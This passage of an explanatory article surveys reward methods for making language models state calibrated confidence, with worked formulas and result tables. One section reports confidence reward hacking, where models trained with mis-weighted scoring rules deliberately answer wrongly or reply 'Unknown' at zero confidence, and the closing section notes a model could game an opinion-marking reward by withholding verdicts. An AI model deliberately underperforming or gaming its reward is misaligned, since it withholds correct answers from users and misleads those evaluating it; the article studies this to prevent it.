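1. Take an existing preference dataset and make two copies of each answer, one with a high number and one with a low number.
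2. Train the reward model further, so that it scores the high number above the low one on chosen answers and the low number above the high one on rejected answers.
3. Run PPO as usual with the corrected reward model.

This table shows what the extra training did to the reward model for Llama 3 8B.

| Comparison | Original reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer: high number preferred to low | 97% | 64% |
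| Worse answer: high number preferred to low | 94% | 38% |
| Better answer preferred to worse, no numbers | 83% | 82% |
| Better answer with a low number preferred to worse answer with a high one | 48% | 69% |

With the original reward model, high stated confidence in the worse answer cancelled out the better answer's advantage. The correction removed most of this effect and left the model's ratings of answers without stated confidence almost unchanged.

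The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the bare answer, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores. If r is the score, a the average and s the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the new reward is

r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5).

Suppose the average score is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 receives a reward of 1.9 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.1 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 receives 0.1 at 90% and 0.9 at 10%. High confidence therefore increases the reward only for answers that score above average. Because the reward changes linearly with the stated confidence, it is always highest at 0% or 100%, even when the model's actual confidence is 60%. PPO-M has a similar limit, because it trains the reward model to tell high numbers from low ones but gives it no target for the middle of the scale.

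### What PPO did to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 20,480 prompts and tested them on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The averages below cover all 24 tests. Comparing the third and fourth rows is most informative because both versions used the same prompts, including some that asked for a confidence number, and only the reward model differed.

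| Version | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 0.38 | 0.56 | 57% |
| PPO, no prompts about confidence | 0.36 | 0.56 | 59% |
| PPO with confidence prompts, original reward model | 0.39 | 0.53 | 59% |
| PPO-M (same prompts, corrected reward model) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 60% |
| PPO-C | 0.30 | 0.56 | 60% |

The corrected reward model gave a lower calibration error in all 24 tests, which is strong evidence that the reward model's bias affects how much confidence a chatbot states. With the original reward model, Llama 3 stated full confidence on almost every school mathematics problem it answered without reasoning, but got 10% of them right.

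The evidence that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse is less consistent. Leng and colleagues describe it as a general effect, and on one dataset they show stated confidence clustering near the top of the scale after either PPO or DPO. But across their 24 tests, plain PPO raised calibration error in 11 and lowered it in 13, partly because accuracy improved. The harm was clearer when the training prompts included a request for a numerical confidence score, because the biased reward model could then score that number.

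The corrections also did little to help the models tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC only returned to the level it had reached after supervised tuning. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, Mistral trained with PPO-M and answering without reasoning had a near-perfect calibration error of 0.01, but its AUROC was 0.51, barely above chance. It was right 89% of the time, so giving every answer a confidence of 9 out of 10 would have produced about the same scores.

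A version of the method for DPO did better on this point. Compared with ordinary DPO on the same data, it raised AUROC in 9 of 12 tests and lowered calibration error in 10. On school mathematics with reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.72.

Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C made the models noticeably less useful. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, Llama 3 scored 8.00 after plain PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. On the harder technical questions of Arena-Hard, both methods scored within a point of plain PPO.

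### Scoring the number against an answer key

Preference data only record which answer people liked better, but when a question has a known answer, developers can use a proper scoring rule to reward calibrated confidence directly. *Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), the method in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, adds a Brier penalty to the usual point for a correct answer. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use the logarithmic score alone.

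Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about the year a tram line opened.

| Stated confidence | RLCR: right / wrong | RLCR: average | Log score: right / wrong | Log score: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 / −0.81 | 0.27 | −0.11 / −2.30 | −0.98 |
| 60% | 0.84 / −0.36 | 0.36 | −0.51 / −0.92 | −0.67 |
| 30% | 0.51 / −0.09 | 0.27 | −1.20 / −0.36 | −0.87 |

The honest number earns the most under both schemes. An ordinary reward for correctness would average 0.6 whatever number the model stated.

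The RLCR experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the 20,000 training examples, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. It had to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state its confidence. The table compares this model with one rewarded only for correct answers, and shows both with and without the analysis step at test time. The six other datasets cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

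| Version | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy | Six other datasets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, told to analyse uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| RLCR, no analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

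The model trained with the correctness reward had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, the same as a model that is right 63% of the time and claims 100% confidence in every answer. Telling it to think about its uncertainty hardly helped. Changing the reward cut the error to 0.09, even without the uncertainty analysis, and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward. The RLCR model produced confidence estimates during training, while the other model did so only in the tests, so some of the gain could come from practice with the format.

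The improvement partly carried over to new subjects. An average error of 0.21 is still large, and on unfamiliar questions the model's confidence in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%. In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR again had a lower error than the correctness reward, at 0.10 compared with 0.26, and 0.25 compared with 0.49 on other subjects. When the researchers first tuned the model on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis, the error on other subjects fell further, to 0.18, but accuracy there also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%.

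Bani-Harouni and colleagues controlled for changes in the answers more strictly. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a finished chatbot, on trivia questions, treating each answer it wrote as fixed and rewarding only the confidence number that followed. Its accuracy stayed at 63% while its ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. The model must therefore have contained useful information about its own errors that its original confidence numbers did not reflect, which supports the view that tuning distorts how models express this information more than it destroys the information itself.

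The improvement carried over only partly to subjects the model had not trained on. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On common-sense questions, ECE barely changed (0.28 before, 0.29 after), though AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. A separate classifier that uses the model's internal activity matched the method on trivia but transferred worse, with an ECE of 0.21 on the medical questions and 0.48 on the common-sense ones.

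Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tried PPO-M and PPO-C on the trivia questions and found little or no benefit. ECE was 0.33 with PPO-M and 0.36 with PPO-C, compared with 0.35 for the untrained chatbot, and AUROC fell. When an answer key exists, training on preferences seems to be a weak substitute for training on the key.

In both experiments, the confidence appears as a number after the answer, as in "The line opened in 2021. Confidence: 6". The answer itself is still worded as a plain statement, so the number helps only readers who see it.

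### Answering wrongly on purpose

A badly designed reward can train a model to give wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly, and to state 0% confidence in them. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*.

Doubling the Brier penalty in RLCR is enough to create the problem. With honest confidence, the average reward becomes

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A question the model has a 30% chance of getting right earns −0.12 on average for an honest attempt and zero for a deliberate failure. If the Brier penalty has its original weight, the honest attempt earns 0.09. With an equally weighted logarithmic score, giving up pays on any question with less than about a 65% chance.

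Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with each scheme. Every version had to state its confidence, so these runs isolate the effect of the reward better than the RLCR comparison does. The table shows accuracy on their modified version of HotpotQA, by difficulty.

| Reward for stated confidence | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
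| Correctness plus double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training with the double Brier score reduced the number of correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected from the formula. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied only "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. That reply wouldn't deceive anyone, but it omits a guess that was right a fifth of the time.

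The damage varied widely between datasets. The double Brier score did no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another. *Rewarding Doubt* avoids the problem despite using the logarithmic score, because its model can't change the answer to suit the confidence. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic score to about 0.19 also prevented hacking in these tests.

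A scheme that in theory gives no incentive to answer wrongly can still lower accuracy. With one such scheme, a hybrid of the two scores, accuracy on the easier problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset, was 33%, compared with 53% with the correctness reward. With the standard Brier version, accuracy on those problems was only about two points lower than with the correctness reward.

The runs also confirm that the reward can push stated confidence in a chosen direction. Tan and colleagues designed a series of reward schemes, from ones that penalize underconfidence more to ones that penalize overconfidence more. The trained models' confidence generally fell as the penalty shifted toward overconfidence, and the model trained only for correctness was the most overconfident. A developer could use such a reward to make a medical chatbot err on the side of doubt. Tan and colleagues leave open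 how to score a question that the provided material doesn't answer. A model could say "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with a confidence near zero, and the two replies need different answer keys.

### Rewarding what a listener believes

Readers respond to tone and detail as well as numbers. In *LACIE* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal use a second model as a listener. A speaker model writes several answers to a trivia question, and the listener, which doesn't have the answer key, decides whether each one sounds sure enough to accept. The researchers then train the speaker with DPO on preference pairs that favor right answers the listener accepts and wrong answers it rejects.

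"It definitely opened in 2019" ranks above "I think it was 2019, but I'm not sure" if the year is right, and below it if the year is wrong. Human raters often miss such errors, but here they are found by checking the year against an answer key.

LACIE uses the same algorithm as ordinary preference training and changes only the judgements. In the paper's human test, participants accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and about as many right ones. The model hedged more and declined to answer more often, so hedging doesn't account for all of the gain. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.12 for LACIE on trivia, well above the 0.02 of their own method, but LACIE doesn't give readers a numerical confidence score to interpret.

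Band, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to whole paragraphs in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. Their model writes a passage on a topic, and a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The model receives more reward when the reader gives the true answer a higher probability.

Suppose a passage says flatly that a tram line opened in 2021, and the reader gives 2019 only a 1% chance. If 2019 is correct, the logarithmic score is ln(0.01), or −4.6. A passage that says "probably 2021, though it may have been 2019" might lead the reader to give 2019 a 30% chance, for a score of −1.2. If 2021 is correct, the flat passage scores slightly better. The score therefore rewards the model for hedging the claims it is likely to get wrong and stating the others plainly.

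Band and colleagues first tuned Llama 2 7B on examples that contained phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of", because reinforcement learning can't reward wording that a model never produces. The finished model was better calibrated than versions tuned for factual accuracy and about as accurate, and it remained better calibrated on scientific and biomedical questions. The weak point of both methods is their reliance on simulated readers. If they interpret "fairly likely" differently from people, the model learns wording that suits the simulated readers rather than people.

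### Rewarding faithful confidence

Methods that use an answer key teach a model to predict whether it is right. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) aim mainly to make a model express its own uncertainty faithfully. "Metacognitive" refers to a model's judgements about its own performance.

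The model gives each sentence it writes a confidence score. The main part of the reward compares that score with the sentence's agreement with other sampled answers, and other parts cover correctness, calibration against the facts, and format. The model must then estimate what share of its sentences had a faithful score. An accurate estimate increases the reward signal for answers that are already more faithful than average.

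For example, suppose three of an answer's four sentences have faithful scores, a share of 0.75. The method calculates

Z = 1 − (estimated share − true share)².

An estimate of 0.65 gives Z = 0.99, and an estimate of 0.25 gives Z = 0.75. The training signal for faithfulness is then multiplied by 1 + Z, which is 1.99 for the first estimate and 1.75 for the second. Because even the poor estimate greatly increases the signal, the step puts more weight on faithfulness in general as well as rewarding self-knowledge. Some of its benefit may come from that extra weight.

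The researchers trained on 2,000 questions about obscure people and things and tested on ten tasks, including mathematics. A faithfulness score of 1 is perfect.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Same reward, no metacognitive step | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
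| With metacognitive step | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| After rewriting the scores as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The metacognitive step made a modest difference for Llama and a very large one for Qwen. Without that step, the same reward did not help Qwen at all. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 on the same tasks, even with a prompt designed to improve their hedging.

The last row is the only one about ordinary prose. Its hedges came from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which replaced the scores with suitable phrases, rather than from reinforcement learning. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues kept the phrasing separate from the reinforcement learning because such training tends to settle on a few stock phrases, and the faithfulness score doesn't penalize repetition. The separation also lets a developer change the style of hedging for a new audience without retraining.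 Human judges preferred the rewritten text to that of an earlier supervised method about 96% of the time, on criteria such as naturalness and helpfulness.

### Adding the hedges afterwards

A model may not need retraining if a second model can add hedges to its answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the answering model unchanged and corrects its text in four steps.

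1. Estimate the model's confidence, for example by asking the question 20 times and counting how many answers agree.
2. Correct that estimate with a curve fitted to questions with known answers.
3. Look up hedges that convey the corrected level of confidence, using a list of phrases that language models have rated.
4. Have another model rewrite the answer with the most suitable of those phrases.

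Suppose 16 of 20 answers (80%) say the line opened in 2021. If the fitted curve shows that answers with 80% agreement are right only 60% of the time, the method looks for phrases that readers take to mean about 60%. It also accounts for how much readers disagree about a phrase, because two hedges can both average 60% even if readers give nearly the same number for one and widely different numbers for the other.

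Across five open models, using agreement between answers as the measure of confidence reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on three datasets. When the researchers fitted the curve on one dataset and used it on another, the reduction was 30% to 62%. Rewriting also worked better than telling the model to hedge. But the researchers measured these gains with three language models in place of human readers, and the error can still be large after being cut in half.

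Yeh and colleagues also report better "faithfulness", but they use the word to mean how unsurprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was right. Their measure depends on whether the answer is correct, whereas faithful marking does not.

Rewriting works with models that developers can't retrain. The reward isn't used to train the original model, so it can't teach that model to give wrong answers on purpose. The disadvantages are that rewriting requires sampling 20 answers to every question and provides no evidence about what preference training does, since the original model never changes.

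### The methods side by side

The measured gains in this table come from different models and tests, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | What earns reward | Answer key needed? | Measured gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-M | High confidence on preferred answers, low on rejected ones | No | Average ECE 0.39 → 0.31 | No loss of accuracy on average |
| PPO-C | High confidence on answers with above-average scores | No | Average ECE 0.39 → 0.30 | No loss of accuracy on average |
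| RLCR | Correctness plus Brier score | Yes | ECE 0.37 → 0.03 on HotpotQA | About 1 point of accuracy |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | Logarithmic score for confidence only | Yes | ECE 0.35 → 0.02 on trivia | None in accuracy |
| LACIE | A listener accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones | Yes | People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers | More refusals |
| Band and colleagues | A reader's accurate forecasts | Yes | Better calibrated paragraphs | Accuracy comparable |
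| Metacognitive feedback | Mainly confidence that matches the model's consistency | Yes, for part of the reward | Faithfulness 0.60 → 0.84 (Llama) | Needs a second model to write hedges |
| Rewriting afterwards | Nothing, no training | Yes, to fit the correction | ECE of wording down 45–59% | 20 sampled answers per question |

### What a reward for marking opinions would measure

None of these methods trains a model to mark evaluations. Most need an answer key, which evaluations lack.

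Methods that don't need an answer key could make matters worse if developers applied them to opinions. PPO-M treats the answer people prefer as the one that deserves high confidence. If raters choose "good investment" over "bad investment" 60% of the time, the corrected reward model learns to prefer a high confidence score on "good investment" at the same rate. Training could then exaggerate that preference, as it does for the verdicts themselves, and the model would state high confidence almost every time. Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference between the answers, which would remove some cases like this but not the verdicts that most raters share.

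Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on human preferences could replace their answer key. For opinions, the stated confidence would then only predict raters' approval. Rewarding consistency also fails, because a model that gives the same unhedged verdict every time looks perfectly faithful.

A reward for marking opinions would have to ask whether a sentence is an evaluation and whether its wording presents it as someone's view. It would also have to penalize needless markers, or the model could earn full marks by writing "in my view" before every fact. Let q be the chance that the judge considers a sentence evaluative, m the penalty for a missing marker and f the penalty for a needless one. Adding the marker is worthwhile if

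qm > (1 − q)f, which simplifies to q > f/(m + f).

If missing and unnecessary markers carry equal penalties, the model should mark any sentence that the judge is more than 50% likely to call evaluative. If the penalty for a missing marker is three times as large, the threshold falls to 25%. These penalties serve the same purpose as the ones for wrong answers, and developers would have to set them by deciding which mistake harms readers more.

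The judge would be the hardest part to build. Trained students agreed poorly on which sentences in a talk were evaluative, and a model trained on such labels would learn one annotator's reading of the borderline cases. A model could also game the reward by never giving a verdict, since it would then leave none unmarked. RLCR prevents the equivalent trick by also rewarding correct answers. This reward would also have to credit answering the user's question, which would conflict with developers' rules against volunteering views on contested topics.

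Using a listener model, as LACIE does, could avoid part of the labelling problem. A developer could ask the listener whose opinion it had read, instead of having a judge inspect the wording. News articles that attribute their opinions can provide the correct answers. A summary of the NATO interview would earn reward if the listener named Alexandr Vondra and lose reward if the listener took his opinion as fact. When the model gives a verdict of its own, the correct answer would be "the chatbot thinks so". This reward would measure whether readers can tell whose view they are reading, and developers wouldn't need to know whether the view is right.
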